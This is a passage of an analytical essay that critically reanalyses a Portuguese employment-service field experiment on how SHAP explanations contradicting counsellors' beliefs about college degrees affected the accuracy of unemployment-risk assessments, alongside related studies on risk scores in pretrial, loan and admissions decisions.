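Suppose the programme has one place and two candidates. Anna's risk of staying unemployed is 80% without the programme and 75% with it. Ben's is 55% without it and 30% with it. If only need counts (α = 1), the place is worth 0.80 for Anna and 0.55 for Ben, so Anna should get it. If only benefit counts (α = 0), the values are 0.05 and 0.25, so Ben should get it. Anna should get the place when α is above about 0.44, and Ben when it is below. A risk score contains no information about the programme's effect, so ranking people by risk is sure to be right for every α only if the programme always helps higher-risk people more. Rambjer notes that existing studies do tend to find larger effects for people at higher risk, but mostly by comparing broad groups, so the pattern may not hold for every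 client.

A counsellor may therefore have good reason to override Anna's "high" rating even while agreeing that her risk is high. If Anna then stays unemployed, the override counts as a mistake when decisions are measured by accuracy.

This doesn't justify the Swedish caseworkers' overrides, because total employment was also lower among the clients of caseworkers who departed from the model more often. The one sign of a trade-off is that caseworkers who were worse than the model at reserving places for people in need had higher employment rates among the clients they sent to programmes. They may have chosen people who benefited more, or people who would have found work anyway.

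### Weighing risk against other aims

Many public decisions serve aims besides reducing risk. A judge deciding whether to jail someone before trial has to consider the person's liberty as well as the chance of a missed court date or a new arrest. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) tested whether seeing a risk score changes how people balance these aims.

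Green and Chen recruited 2,140 members of the public online. About half considered defendants awaiting trial, and the others considered applications for government loans meant to help people on low incomes improve their homes. In each setting, some participants saw a model's risk score and some didn't. Some estimated each person's risk, while others decided whether to release the defendant or approve the loan. Green and Chen separated these tasks because estimating a risk could make someone pay more attention to it when deciding. They used the average estimate for each defendant or applicant to represent how risky the decision-makers thought that person was.

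In the loan setting, the scores greatly improved participants' estimates of the risk of default. The quality of the estimates rose from 0.75 to 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the average estimate fell from 38.5% to 24.3%. The rejection rate hardly changed (22.1% without scores and 23.1% with them), although the lower estimates should have led to more approvals, because participants who saw the scores had become more cautious. They rejected an applicant with an estimated risk of 30% about 19% of the time, compared with 9% among participants who hadn't seen a score. The share of decisions that matched the eventual outcome fell from 72.2% to 70.5%, even though the estimates were better.

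In the pretrial setting, this share rose from 56.7% to 58.4%. Participants with scores became more lenient towards defendants they saw as low-risk and harsher towards those they saw as high-risk. Green and Chen used a simulation to separate the effect of this change in how participants weighed risk from the effect of better estimates. The change made decisions more accurate but also widened the gap between the detention rates of Black and white defendants by 1.9 percentage points. Whether the decisions improved depends on how much the wider gap matters compared with the gain in accuracy.

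Participants didn't seem to notice that they were treating risk differently. Those who had seen scores even expressed less support for basing decisions on risk.

Green and Chen's participants were not officials, and they saw scores without explanations. A list of only the features that raise a person's risk might draw even more attention to risk. A contradicting explanation might reduce that attention if it made an official doubt the score. Green and Chen's results can't show which effect would be larger, but they do show that researchers could measure an improvement in risk estimates and still miss that decisions got worse.

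### Decisions without an agreed right answer

Some decisions can't be judged right or wrong even years later. A selective university chooses a class with several aims in mind, and nobody can say for certain that a rejected applicant should have been admitted. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured only whether a different score would have changed the decision.

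Researchers worked with an American university during its 2021–22 admissions cycle and built two models that predicted admission about equally well. The models scored each of the 19,545 applicants from 1 to 10 and disagreed on 73% of them. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's score admissions officers saw. When the models disagreed, seeing the higher score raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33), which is too small to distinguish from zero.

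Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions changed little depending on which score they saw. However, their estimate does not rule out a sizable effect. The 95% confidence interval for the change in an applicant's chance of admission runs from a fall of about 0.2 percentage points to a rise of about 1.1. Because the university admitted only about 4% of these applicants, a rise of 1.1 points would increase that chance by roughly a quarter.

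Researchers could test explanations by showing officials the same score with or without its list of reasons and recording how often the decision changed. If they also asked officials about their beliefs beforehand, they could see whether explanations that contradicted those beliefs changed more decisions than other explanations did. The institution would still have to say what it wants from its decisions, and how much each aim counts, before anyone could judge whether the changes were improvements.

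## The employment-service experiment and how it identified a contradiction

The field experiment gave some counsellors a risk score with a list of reasons and others only the score. Wan and colleagues looked at which ratings counsellors had changed and inferred that counsellors thought a college degree lowers the risk of long-term unemployment. They didn't ask counsellors directly. They then compared the inferred belief with how the model treated degrees, so anything the experiment can show about contradicting explanations depends on that inference.

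### Six job centres in Portugal

Wan and colleagues describe the host only as a public employment service in the European Union, but it is almost certainly Portugal's agency, IEFP. The software's screens have Portuguese labels, and one feature in the data is "PALOP", the Portuguese abbreviation for the African countries where Portuguese is an official language. *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022), a guide to designing transparent systems, describes the same arrangement at IEFP, where counsellors saw low, medium and high categories together with SHAP factors. Leid Zejnilović, one of the experimenters, had worked with Martínez de Rituerto de Troya and colleagues on their prototype for IEFP.

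The experiment ran from October 2019 to June 2020 in six job centres. The team randomly chose three centres to receive explanations, which their 79 counsellors saw, while the 77 counsellors in the other three saw none. Technical limitations ruled out randomising individual counsellors. Within a centre, clients went to whichever counsellor was free when they registered.

With only six centres, the two groups could easily have differed by chance. In their earlier paper on the experiment, Wan and colleagues found no significant differences in the counsellors' age, education, gender or length of service, but monthly caseloads did differ (p = 0.04). The centres ranged in size from 3,743 to 13,139 registrations during the experiment, although the two groups' totals were similar, at 23,621 in the centres with explanations and 21,261 in the others.

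The last months of the experiment overlapped with the coronavirus pandemic. In all six centres, monthly appointments were 12% to 27% lower than before the experiment, and the average drop was about the same in both groups. But the model was trained on data from earlier years, so it was predicting outcomes in a different labour market.

The team collected outcomes in December 2021, about a year and a half after the last clients had registered. That was late enough to tell whether each client had passed twelve months of unemployment.

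### What counsellors saw and recorded

The team's XGBoost model used 95 features, 89 about the client and six about the job centre. Every counsellor saw the client's score and category. Wan and colleagues treated "high" as a prediction of long-term unemployment, and "medium" and "low" as predictions that the client would avoid it.

In the three centres with explanations, a panel headed "Principais Factores" (main factors) also listed six features and the direction of each one's effect. SHAP chose them according to the client's category:

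| Category | Features on the list |
|---|---|
| High | The six that raised the risk most |
| Medium | The three that raised it most and the three that lowered it most |
| Low | The six that lowered the risk most |

A degree could therefore appear on a high-risk client's screen only as a factor that raised the risk. *Think About the Stakeholders First!* says the explanations at IEFP were meant to show why a person was in a category and what could reduce a high-risk person's chances of staying unemployed. The line about college could serve only the first purpose, because a client cannot undo a degree.

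The counsellor then kept the model's category or replaced it, and rated their confidence in the final assessment from 1 to 5. They could run the model again at any time, for example while talking to the client. They received no feedback on whether their assessments proved correct, so a counsellor who was wrong about graduates was unlikely to find out from the experiment.

Counsellors in both groups also saw a rating from an older model, because the service's internal rules still required it. It is unclear how much attention they paid to it. When Martínez de Rituerto de Troya and colleagues interviewed counsellors before the experiment, some said they didn't understand the risk report then in use and ignored it when planning a client's support.

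### How counsellors worked with the tool

Members of the same team also studied how counsellors used the risk assessments. In *Algorithmic Long-Term Unemployment Risk Assessment in Use*, Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues (2020) used several research methods to examine two tendencies, detachment from decisions and attachment to them. They concluded that getting the promised benefits of data-driven decisions in a public agency is complicated.

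Overrides mostly show the views of attached counsellors, who treat the decision as their own. A detached counsellor who accepts whatever category appears may have firm beliefs about graduates, but the data will not show those beliefs.

*Think About the Stakeholders First!* cites the 2020 study as finding that explanations increased counsellors' confidence but somewhat reduced the quality of their decisions. The 2020 study came out before the team had collected the December 2021 outcomes, so any measure of decision quality in it must have used something else.

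*Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2021), a later paper on the field trial, reported a small gain in confidence and a negligible effect on quality. It described how trust, reluctance to rely on algorithms, and experts' rules of thumb interacted. Only the rules of thumb resemble the beliefs Wan and colleagues were trying to identify. However, a general dislike of the model would lead counsellors to change ratings for all kinds of clients, so it wouldn't by itself explain why they treated graduates differently.

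### Two regressions

To find a contradiction, Wan and colleagues needed a simple description of the model's behaviour and another of the counsellors' beliefs. They used LASSO for both. LASSO is a form of regression that penalises large coefficients, so that features which add little to the prediction drop out. It chooses the coefficients β that minimise

prediction error + λ × (|β₁| + |β₂| + … ),

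where a larger λ leaves fewer features. To set the penalty, Wan and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the regression to nine tenths of the data and tests it on the remaining tenth.

One regression related a client's features to whether the model rated the client high. The other related the same features to whether the counsellor lowered, kept or raised the rating. Both used only the control group, whose counsellors had seen no explanations. This was sensible, because explanations could have changed which ratings counsellors overrode.

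Nine features survived in each regression. The table shows most of them, with a dash where LASSO dropped the feature:

| Feature | Association with a "high" rating from the model | Association with a downward override |
|---|---|---|
| Receives social integration subsidy (a benefit for people on very low incomes) | +1.163 | – |
| Over 56 | +0.518 | – |
| Left last job by mutual agreement | +0.347 | – |
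| Last contract ended | −0.304 | – |
| Age | +0.133 | −0.001 |
| **College education** | **+0.127** | **+0.464** |
| Has a personal employment plan | – | +0.196 |
| Was a student | – | +0.099 |
| Number of job-training interventions | – | +0.061 |
| Previously long-term unemployed | – | +0.052 |

The model tended to rate graduates as higher-risk, and counsellors tended to lower graduates' ratings. Wan and colleagues concluded that counsellors believed a degree reduces the risk of long-term unemployment, whereas a high-risk client's list would show a degree as increasing it.

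The coefficients are easier to interpret as odds. Each outcome has its own coefficient for a feature, and the difference between two of them determines how the feature changes the odds. For the model's ratings, the college coefficient is +0.127 for "high" and −0.127 for the alternative, a difference of 0.254. A degree therefore multiplies the odds of a "high" rating by e^0.254, or about 1.3. This compares graduates with non-graduates who are alike in the other eight features, so graduates could still have lower scores on average than non-graduates.

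For overrides, the coefficients on college are +0.464 for lowering the rating, −0.075 for keeping it and −0.389 for raising it. The first two differ by 0.539, so a degree multiplies the odds of lowering the rating rather than keeping it by e^0.539, or about 1.7. For example, if counsellors lowered 20% of ratings for non-graduates and kept the rest, they would lower about 30% for otherwise similar graduates.

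College has by far the largest coefficient for downward overrides. In Wan and colleagues' earlier analysis, college was also associated with downward overrides, and having only a ninth-grade education was associated with upward ones. These opposite associations make it less likely that the result for college is due to chance.

### Why college was the only contradiction

The method could find a contradiction only for a feature that survived both regressions, and only age and college did. The coefficients for age in the regression on overrides were tiny, and counsellors were slightly more likely to keep the model's ratings for older clients. Wan and colleagues therefore saw no strong conflict for age, which left college as the only candidate.

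Features other than degrees could also have produced contradictions on the counsellors' screens. Wan and colleagues inferred that counsellors also associate a personal employment plan with lower risk. If SHAP listed such a plan among the six features that raised a client's risk, the list would contradict that inferred belief, just as a list with college on it would. But the team's analysis would count the list as free of conflict, because the plan had dropped out of the regression on the model's ratings. The same applies to having been a student and to job training. The papers don't report how often these features appeared on high-risk clients' lists.

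The regression on the model's ratings shows only indirectly what appeared on the screens. It gives one average coefficient for each feature, but in XGBoost a degree can raise one person's score and lower another's. The team had the SHAP list for each client. For high-risk clients, every item on it raised the score, so the only unknown was what the counsellor believed about each item.

Wan and colleagues counted a high-risk case as a conflict if college was among the six features on its list. They applied the same rule in the control group, using the list that the counsellor would have seen in one of the other centres. This let them compare similar graduates whose counsellors did and did not see the explanation, which is much better than comparing graduates with non-graduates.

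However, the mark describes the client's list, not the counsellor's belief. If counsellors respond badly to lists that include college, the contradiction may be the reason, but there may be another, such as confusion at seeing "college education" given as a reason for high risk. A stronger test would show the same list to counsellors who believe that degrees lower risk and to counsellors who don't, and check whether only the first group responds badly.

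### One belief for everyone

Wan and colleagues pooled all the control group's overrides in one regression and assumed that counsellors held the resulting beliefs collectively. They then attributed those beliefs to the counsellors in other centres who saw explanations. They did not measure the beliefs of these counsellors, whose reactions the experiment was meant to explain.

A pooled result can hide large differences between people. In the example above, counsellors lowered 20% of non-graduates' ratings and 30% of graduates'. Every counsellor may have followed this pattern, but the overall figures would be the same if a quarter of them lowered 60% of graduates' ratings and the rest lowered 20%, as they did for non-graduates. Three quarters of the counsellors would then have shown no sign of the belief, and the explanation "college education: raises risk" might not contradict anything they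 thought.

Wan and colleagues base their use of a short list of beliefs on psychological research by Tania Lombrozo and by Hongjing Lu and others, who found that people prefer simple explanations and expect a few strong causes rather than many weak ones. A regression that keeps only a few features would then be a fair approximation of how counsellors think.

Their earlier paper tested this on the counsellors' final ratings. The version of LASSO that predicted best kept 62 coefficients for an individual counsellor, 121 for all counsellors together and 145 for the model. Wan and colleagues take this as evidence that human judgement is sparser than the algorithm.

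The numbers are weaker evidence than they look. LASSO usually keeps fewer features when it has fewer cases to learn from, and one counsellor handles far fewer cases than the whole group. Counsellors' ratings also vary for reasons that aren't in the data, so weak patterns are harder to detect in them than in the model's ratings, which its features determine exactly. The 62 coefficients are also too many to count as a short list of strong beliefs.

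The jump from 62 to 121 also casts some doubt on the earlier paper's explicit assumption that individual counsellors tend to find the same features important. If they all relied on the same features, pooling their decisions should not add many new ones. Some of the increase presumably comes from having more data, but some may come from counsellors disagreeing about which features matter.

It is still plausible that the counsellors share beliefs, since they work for one agency, follow the same rules and meet similar clients. The idea that education helps people find work is common, and I expect most of them would agree with it. A short questionnaire would have settled whether they do.

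### Other reasons to lower a graduate's rating

A counsellor may lower a graduate's rating simply because they think the model exaggerates the extra risk. In that case, the explanation doesn't contradict their beliefs. The final ratings also don't isolate counsellors' own views. In their earlier paper, Wan and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings, strictly speaking, reflect the judgement of "algorithm + human", but assume that the ratings are close to human judgement alone.

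Another explanation involves the older model. If it gave graduates lower ratings than the new one did, counsellors who sided with it would lower many graduates' ratings, even if they had no opinion of their own about degrees. Neither paper on the experiment compares the two models' ratings, so this remains possible.

Part of the pattern could also arise because the model gives graduates more "high" ratings, and counsellors can lower a "high" rating but not a "low" one. If counsellors changed only "high" ratings and lowered the same share of them for everyone, the odds of a downward override would still be higher for graduates, but by a factor of at most 1.3. The regression estimates a factor of about 1.7. The comparison is rough because LASSO shrinks its coefficients, but it suggests that counsellors did treat graduates differently.

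They may have been responding to something associated with a college degree rather than to the degree itself. LASSO tends to keep one of several related features and drop the rest, so "college education" could partly stand for the kinds of work that graduates look for. It could also stand for things missing from the model's data, such as how motivated a client seemed.

The control group's results give some support to this last possibility, or to the idea that the model overrated graduates. Among clients whom the model rated high, Wan and colleagues found that overriding the rating reduced accuracy much less when college would have been on the list than when it would not. The counsellors' doubts about graduates' ratings may therefore have contained some useful information, even though the experiment treats them as a belief that conflicts with the model.

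## What the experiment found about accuracy, and how firm the finding is

Counsellors' final assessments were less accurate when the screen listed "college education" among the reasons for a client's high risk. Wan and colleagues found this in 5,728 cases that the model had rated high-risk, about one for every eight registrations at the six job centres during the experiment. The drop in accuracy was large, but the evidence that the list caused it comes from comparing three job centres with three others.

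A retained "high" counts as accurate if the client became long-term unemployed, and an override counts as accurate if the client did not.

### The extra fall when college was on the list

The explanation centres are the three that showed lists, and the control centres are the other three. A college case is one in which college was on the client's list, or would have been if the centre had shown one.

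Accuracy could differ between the two sets of centres for reasons that have nothing to do with degrees. The counsellors in one set might be better judges of everybody. Wan and colleagues therefore measured the difference between the centres in college cases and in all other cases, and looked at how much larger it was in college cases. Statisticians call this extra difference an interaction. The table gives accuracy in percentage points, relative to other cases at the control centres:

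| | Control centres | Explanation centres | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other cases | 0 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| College cases | +3.1 | −10.8 | −13.9 |

Explanations were associated with a 3.5-percentage-point fall in accuracy generally, and a further fall of 10.4 points (standard error 3.0) when college was on the list. The explanation centres therefore made about 14 more wrong assessments per 100 college cases than the control centres. If the cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the further fall would run from about 4.5 to 16.3 points.

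These figures adjust for the client's risk score and quarter of registration. Wan and colleagues first describe the model as a logistic regression but later say they estimated it as a linear one, so its coefficients are differences in percentage points.

This need not conflict with the negligible effect on decision quality that Zejnilović and colleagues reported in 2021 for the same trial. Wan and colleagues don't say how many college cases there were, but their standard errors suggest about a quarter of the high-risk cases. If so, accuracy would have fallen by about 6 points on average across all high-risk cases. If explanations made no difference for clients rated medium or low risk, for whom Wan and colleagues report no results, accuracy across all registrations would have fallen by less than one point. The 2021 paper may also have measured decision quality differently.

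### Retained and overridden ratings

A second analysis separated the ratings that counsellors retained from those they overrode. The published table lists coefficients that have to be added together to compare the two sets of centres. For overridden college cases, the sum is −2.4 − 4.9 + 4.7 − 16.6 = −19.2 points. The same arithmetic gives the other differences between explanation centres and control centres:

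| | Difference in accuracy | Difference in confidence (scale of 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| College cases, retained | −7.3 points | +0.165 |
| College cases, overridden | −19.2 points | −0.058 |
| Other cases, retained | −2.4 points | −0.006 |
| Other cases, overridden | +2.3 points | +0.102 |

A rough calculation from the published standard errors, again treating cases as independent, gives a standard error of about 3.5 points for each of the two differences in college accuracy. The 7.3-point difference is therefore only about twice its standard error, while the 19.2-point difference is more than five times as large as its standard error.

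Wan and colleagues describe the effect on confidence as polarising, with counsellors surer of themselves when they retained a graduate's rating and less sure when they overrode it. The increase is fairly clear. The decrease of 0.058 is small, and the same rough calculation gives it a standard error of about 0.04, so it could easily be chance. (The published coefficient of −0.331 looks much more dramatic, but it measures how far overridden college cases depart from what the other three groups would suggest.)

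Counsellors at the control centres apparently felt comfortable overriding a graduate's "high" rating, and the list may have made counsellors less comfortable doing so. At the control centres, counsellors were less confident when they overrode a rating than when they retained one, by 0.191, except in graduates' cases, where they were more confident by 0.158. At the explanation centres, counsellors who overrode a graduate's rating were slightly less confident than those who retained it.

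The counsellors who retained graduates' ratings at the explanation centres are the more worrying group, because they were more confident and less accurate than their colleagues elsewhere. An agency that used confidence to decide which assessments to double-check would have chosen the wrong ones.

### Why the split can mislead

Wan and colleagues conclude that most of the loss in accuracy came from cases in which counsellors overrode the model. Comparing the overridden cases can't establish this, because the list may have changed which ratings counsellors overrode. The overridden graduates at the explanation centres may therefore differ from those at the control centres.

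In a hypothetical group of 100 graduates rated high risk, 60 will become long-term unemployed. Without a list, counsellors override 50 of the ratings, 30 of them correctly, and retain the other 50, 40 of them correctly. Suppose a list leads them to retain ten ratings they would otherwise have correctly overridden, and changes nothing else.

| | Correct when overridden | Correct when retained | Correct overall |
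|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 30 of 50 (60%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 70 |
| With the list | 20 of 40 (50%) | 40 of 60 (67%) | 60 |

Accuracy falls in both columns, although the counsellors treated 90 of the 100 graduates as before. Both falls come from the other ten, whose ratings the counsellors stopped overriding when they should have continued, so the lower figures do not show that the counsellors had become worse at overriding.

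The overall fall doesn't have this problem because it includes every high-risk case, whatever the counsellor did. The first analysis is therefore better evidence about whether the list did harm, and the second is useful mainly for describing whom counsellors overrode.

### How well counsellors picked the graduates to override

Accuracy in the two groups is easier to interpret when converted into the share of clients who became long-term unemployed. That share equals the accuracy for retained ratings and 100% minus the accuracy for overridden ones. A counsellor with good judgement will retain "high" for people who stay unemployed and override it for people who find work, so the gap between the two shares measures how well counsellors chose.

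The published table leaves out the intercept, so the shares themselves are unknown. Suppose that 70% of the clients whose ratings counsellors retained in other cases at the control centres became long-term unemployed. The remaining figures follow from the coefficients:

| | Long-term unemployed among retained | Long-term unemployed among overridden | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control centres, other cases | 70.0% | 73.3% | −3.3 |
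| Control centres, college cases | 69.1% | 46.5% | +22.6 |
| Explanation centres, other cases | 67.6% | 71.0% | −3.4 |
| Explanation centres, college cases | 61.8% | 65.7% | −3.9 |

A different starting figure would change all four gaps by the same amount, so the differences between them would stay the same. The gap was 25.9 points wider in college cases than in other cases at the control centres, and 0.5 points narrower at the explanation centres.

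Counsellors who saw no list predicted much more accurately whether graduates would find work than whether other clients would. Counsellors who saw the list were no more accurate for graduates than for other clients.

The counsellors at the control centres evidently knew something about graduates, because overriding was associated with only 15.6 points lower accuracy in college cases, compared with 43.3 points in their other cases.

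Everyone in a college case has a degree, so counsellors couldn't use the belief that degrees help people find work to decide which graduates' scores to override. They must have also used other information, such as what the person had studied or how the interview went. Ernst and colleagues found signs of such private information among Flemish counsellors, though not specifically about graduates.

The belief may also have been partly right about graduates as a group. The standard errors suggest that counsellors overrode roughly half of the college cases and somewhat more than a quarter of the others. Combined with the 70% starting figure, those proportions imply that about 58% of graduates in college cases at the control centres became long-term unemployed, compared with about 71% of other clients with the same risk score. The model would then have overstated graduates' risk, but a counsellor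 who overrode every graduate would still have been wrong more often than right.

One flaw in the analysis may make the control group look more accurate than it was. A higher risk score should make keeping a "high" rating more likely to be correct and overriding it less likely to be correct. Wan and colleagues' regression has a single coefficient for the risk score, which assumes that a higher score improves accuracy in both cases. If graduates rated high tend to have scores only just above the cut-off, overrides of their ratings would look more accurate than they should. This is less of a problem for the comparison between explanation centres and control centres, provided that graduates' scores were similar in both.

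### Whether graduates had different prospects in the two sets of centres

The centres served different local labour markets, and graduates may have found work more easily in some than in others. A retained "high" is accurate only if the client stays unemployed, so a good local market for graduates lowers the measured accuracy of counsellors who retain that score, even if no explanation misled them.

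The relationship between a person's features and their prospects may vary by region. Martínez de Rituerto de Troya and colleagues trained separate models for different regions of Portugal. These had similar precision to the national model but higher recall, meaning they found a larger share of the long-term unemployed people. The experiment's model included features of the job centre, so it could have learned some of this variation, but only from older data.

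However, a general difference in graduates' job prospects would not explain the results. If graduates near the explanation centres had found work more easily, retained ratings there would have been less accurate and overrides more accurate, but both were less accurate.

Differences in local job prospects could explain why accuracy fell more for overrides, the result that Wan and colleagues emphasise, but not why it fell for both overrides and retained ratings. If graduates near the explanation centres were 6 points more likely to become long-term unemployed, retained ratings would be 6 points more accurate and overrides 6 points less accurate. Accuracy actually fell by 7.3 points for retained ratings and 19.2 points for overrides, so without this effect it would have fallen by about 13 points in each group.

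The effect on the overall estimate is also small. If counsellors overrode about half of the college cases, a general change in graduates' prospects would make about as many assessments right as it made wrong.

A subtler local difference could still produce the result, because graduates may be easier to judge in some places than in others. If a large employer near one control centre regularly hires engineers, its counsellors can override the ratings of engineers, keep those of history graduates, and be right most of the time. Counsellors in a town without such an employer have no comparable information. Differences of this kind would make the control centres better at choosing which graduates to override, whether or not any counsellor saw a list on screen.

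At the explanation centres, graduates whose "high" rating the counsellor retained were 7.3 points less likely to stay unemployed. Another possible explanation for this is that the list helped counsellors plan better support. If so, the analysis counts successful support as a loss of accuracy. This would not explain why graduates whose ratings counsellors overrode did so much worse, unless counsellors had also moved help away from them.

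### What six centres can show

Wan and colleagues don't mention adjusting for the grouping of cases. They appear to have calculated their standard errors as if the 5,728 cases were independent, even though they assigned explanations by centre rather than by client. Anything unusual about how a centre deals with graduates affects all of its college cases, and collecting more cases from the same centre doesn't average it out. The same applies on a smaller scale to the 156 counsellors, who handled an average of about 37 cases each.

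Six centres are too few for a test at the level of centres to prove much. Such a test measures how much lower accuracy was in college cases than in other cases at each centre, then compares the average for the three explanation centres with the average for the three control centres. Random assignment makes the 20 ways to choose three centres out of six equally likely.

In a centre-level test, the strongest possible result would be for the three explanation centres to have the three largest falls. By chance, that would happen in one of the 20 possible assignments. The reverse assignment gives an equally large difference in the other direction, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The published p-value for the interaction is below 0.001.

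The effect may still be real. How much the grouping matters depends on how much centres would have differed anyway, which nobody has reported. Suppose the gap in accuracy between college and other cases normally varies between centres with a standard deviation of 5 points. That variation alone would give the difference between two averages of three centres a standard error of 5 × √(2/3), or about 4.1 points. Combined with the published standard error of 3.0, the total would be √(3.0² + 4.1²), or about 5.1. The estimated fall of 10.4 points would then be about twice its standard error, rather than three and a half times. With only six centres, that ratio is too small to rule out chance by the usual standard.

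In their earlier paper, Wan and colleagues answered a similar worry about their finding that explanations raised counsellors' confidence more when the listed features matched those the counsellors seemed to rely on. The extra confidence was 0.028 when they compared clients with at least four matching features to clients with at most two. It grew to 0.078 when the comparison group had at most one match and to 0.284 when it had none. They argued that differences between centres were highly unlikely to produce such a regular pattern.

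The argument has some force, but it concerns confidence. Clients with many matches also tend to be older people on income support, so the same pattern could appear if counsellors at the explanation centres simply felt surer about such clients. The earlier paper also used a randomisation test, which should suit a small experiment, but the team drew at random from individual observations. A test that followed the design would have reassigned whole centres.

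Other facts support the result. The counsellors in the two groups were similar in everything the team compared except caseload. More importantly, the interaction cancels out anything that affects graduates and other clients equally, such as a weak local economy or careless staff, so an alternative explanation has to involve graduates in particular.

The way the team chose college makes that condition easier to meet than it seems. They looked for features that counsellors at the control centres treated unusually, found college, and then compared the same control centres with the explanation centres on college cases. If counsellors at those three control centres already treated graduates differently from counsellors elsewhere, the search would probably have picked out college for that reason, and the comparison would then have found the same difference. Using separate sets of control cases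 for the search and the comparison would not have solved this, because both sets would come from the same three centres. Wan and colleagues do not report checking whether counsellors at all six centres were equally good at judging graduates before October 2019. If older records showed that they were, the explanation would be a much more convincing cause of the later difference.

### The pandemic

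Every client in the experiment spent part of their first year of unemployment in the coronavirus pandemic. A client who registered at the start of October 2019 had looked for work for about five months before the pandemic reached Portugal, while one who registered in June 2020 did their whole first year of searching during it.

Accuracy was 8.4 points higher for clients who registered in the first quarter of 2020 than for those who registered in late 2019, and 7.6 points higher for those who registered in the second quarter. This is probably because hiring collapsed and more of the people rated high stayed unemployed, so "high" was the right answer more often. Counsellors did not feel more accurate, and their confidence was 0.199 lower in the second quarter of 2020 than in late 2019.

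The regression lets average accuracy differ by quarter, so a shock that hit all the centres equally can't explain the result. It doesn't account for a shock that hit graduates harder in some places than in others. For example, a counsellor might have overridden a graduate's rating in February because the client had a hotel management job lined up for Easter, but the hotel had closed by then. If more graduates near the explanation centres depended on tourism, sound overrides there would have turned out wrong more often. But such a shock would also have made retained ratings for graduates more accurate, and they became less accurate.

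The pandemic also makes it harder to generalize the result to ordinary times, even if the list did cause it. Counsellors' private information about who was about to find work was presumably less useful in 2020 than usual, so a list that distracted them from it might do more damage in a normal year. But relying on a model trained before the pandemic was also riskier in 2020.

### Later studies

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the experiment or a reanalysis of its data that accounts for differences between centres. Research on related questions shows that better designs are feasible.

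The closest study is a field experiment in the Swiss canton of Fribourg. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) analyses 3,183 job seekers who registered between October 2013 and February 2014, and their 86 caseworkers. An algorithm predicted how long each person would be unemployed. The employment service showed each caseworker this prediction for a randomly selected half of their cases, after asking for their own. Both halves therefore involved the same caseworkers and the same local labour market, and the researchers had a direct record of what the caseworkers expected.

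The study shows that a prediction can change the outcome it predicts. The service wanted caseworkers to do more for people at risk of long unemployment, but they put more effort into people with short predicted durations, who then left unemployment even sooner. If Portuguese counsellors had likewise worked harder for the graduates they considered low-risk, their overrides would have become more accurate, so this behaviour can't account for the fall in accuracy. The study can't show what a contradicting explanation does, because the caseworkers saw predictions without reasons.

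Experiments on explanations can use the same approach. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes a design in which each analyst reviews some cases with a SHAP-style explanation and some with none, and a statistical model that accounts for differences between analysts. In an employment office, this design would remove most doubts about local conditions. But a counsellor who has read that a degree raises one client's risk may remember it when the next graduate's case comes without a list, and the measured effect of the list would then be too small.

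Evidence from outside government supports the general idea that explanations can make decisions worse. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, studied a large multinational fashion company. They looked at whether people could interpret the algorithm, not whether its reasons contradicted people's beliefs. The Portuguese experiment remains the only field evidence on how accurate decisions are when the reasons do contradict those beliefs.

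## Why people respond as they do to a contradicting explanation

Even if the list did make counsellors worse at judging graduates, the experiment doesn't show how. The team recorded what counsellors decided and how confident they felt, but not what they looked at, what they asked the client or how they interpreted the line about college. Researchers have proposed several accounts of what happens between reading an explanation and making a decision. An official might fixate on the surprising feature, feel less sure because the listed reasons are unfamiliar, learn only from reasons they already agree with, or conclude that the model has made a mistake. These accounts differ in their predictions about how often officials override the score, how well they choose which cases to override, and how confident they are.

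### Attention

Wan and colleagues attribute their result to attention. A counsellor who thinks degrees help people find work is surprised to see "college education" among the reasons for a high risk, and dwells on it. That leaves less attention for other facts about the client, such as what they studied or how the interview went. The counsellor also overestimates how much the degree affects the client's prospects, which Wan and colleagues call causal overattribution. Dealing with the conflict also takes mental effort.

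The idea comes from research in the 1970s by the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Susan Fiske on salience, meaning how much something stands out. In one experiment, people watched a conversation and thought that whichever speaker they were facing had more influence on it.

If this account is right, officials should make worse decisions when the list contains a contradiction, because they neglect useful facts. The account doesn't predict how often they will override the rating. A counsellor preoccupied with the degree might override every graduate's rating in disbelief, or might stop overriding because the screen now gives a reason for the rating. To explain counsellors' confidence, Wan and colleagues suggest that the list made the conflict more obvious to those who overrode a graduate's rating, which unsettled them, and cleared up some confusion for those who kept it.

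The best evidence that the list distracted counsellors from things they knew about graduates is how well they chose which graduates' scores to override. Overriding went with a loss of accuracy. At the control centres, that loss was 27.7 percentage points smaller for graduates than for other people, but at the explanation centres it was only 11.1 points smaller. This difference is consistent with distraction, though nobody measured the counsellors' attention.

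In a think-aloud study by Chen and colleagues, participants guessed a person's profession from a biography in which software had coloured the words that most affected the model's prediction. The colours distracted some participants. One complained that the colours made them "think less", even when the coloured words were uninformative. Another described scanning the coloured words instead of reading the text.

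The researchers also tested explanations that showed the two most similar past cases, with the model's predictions and the true answers. Participants could read the new case first and then look at these examples. The difference between feature and example explanations was clearest when the model was wrong and the participant, working alone, had been right. Participants gave up their correct answer in 18 of 31 such cases when they saw features, and in 14 of 38 when they saw examples.

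However, the coloured words distracted people whether or not they contradicted anything. The attention account therefore explains the Portuguese result only if a contradicting line distracts people more than the other five lines on the screen. That is plausible, but "college education" could also stand out because it is odd to see in a list of risks, even for a counsellor with no firm view about degrees.

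### Confirmation

In their earlier paper, Wan and colleagues proposed that people become more confident when the listed reasons match their own. A counsellor who thinks that age and income support are signs of a long search sees both on the screen, takes this as confirmation, and feels surer of the assessment. They worry that this could be unfair, because a counsellor who can help only one of two clients with the same high risk may choose the one whose list looks more familiar.

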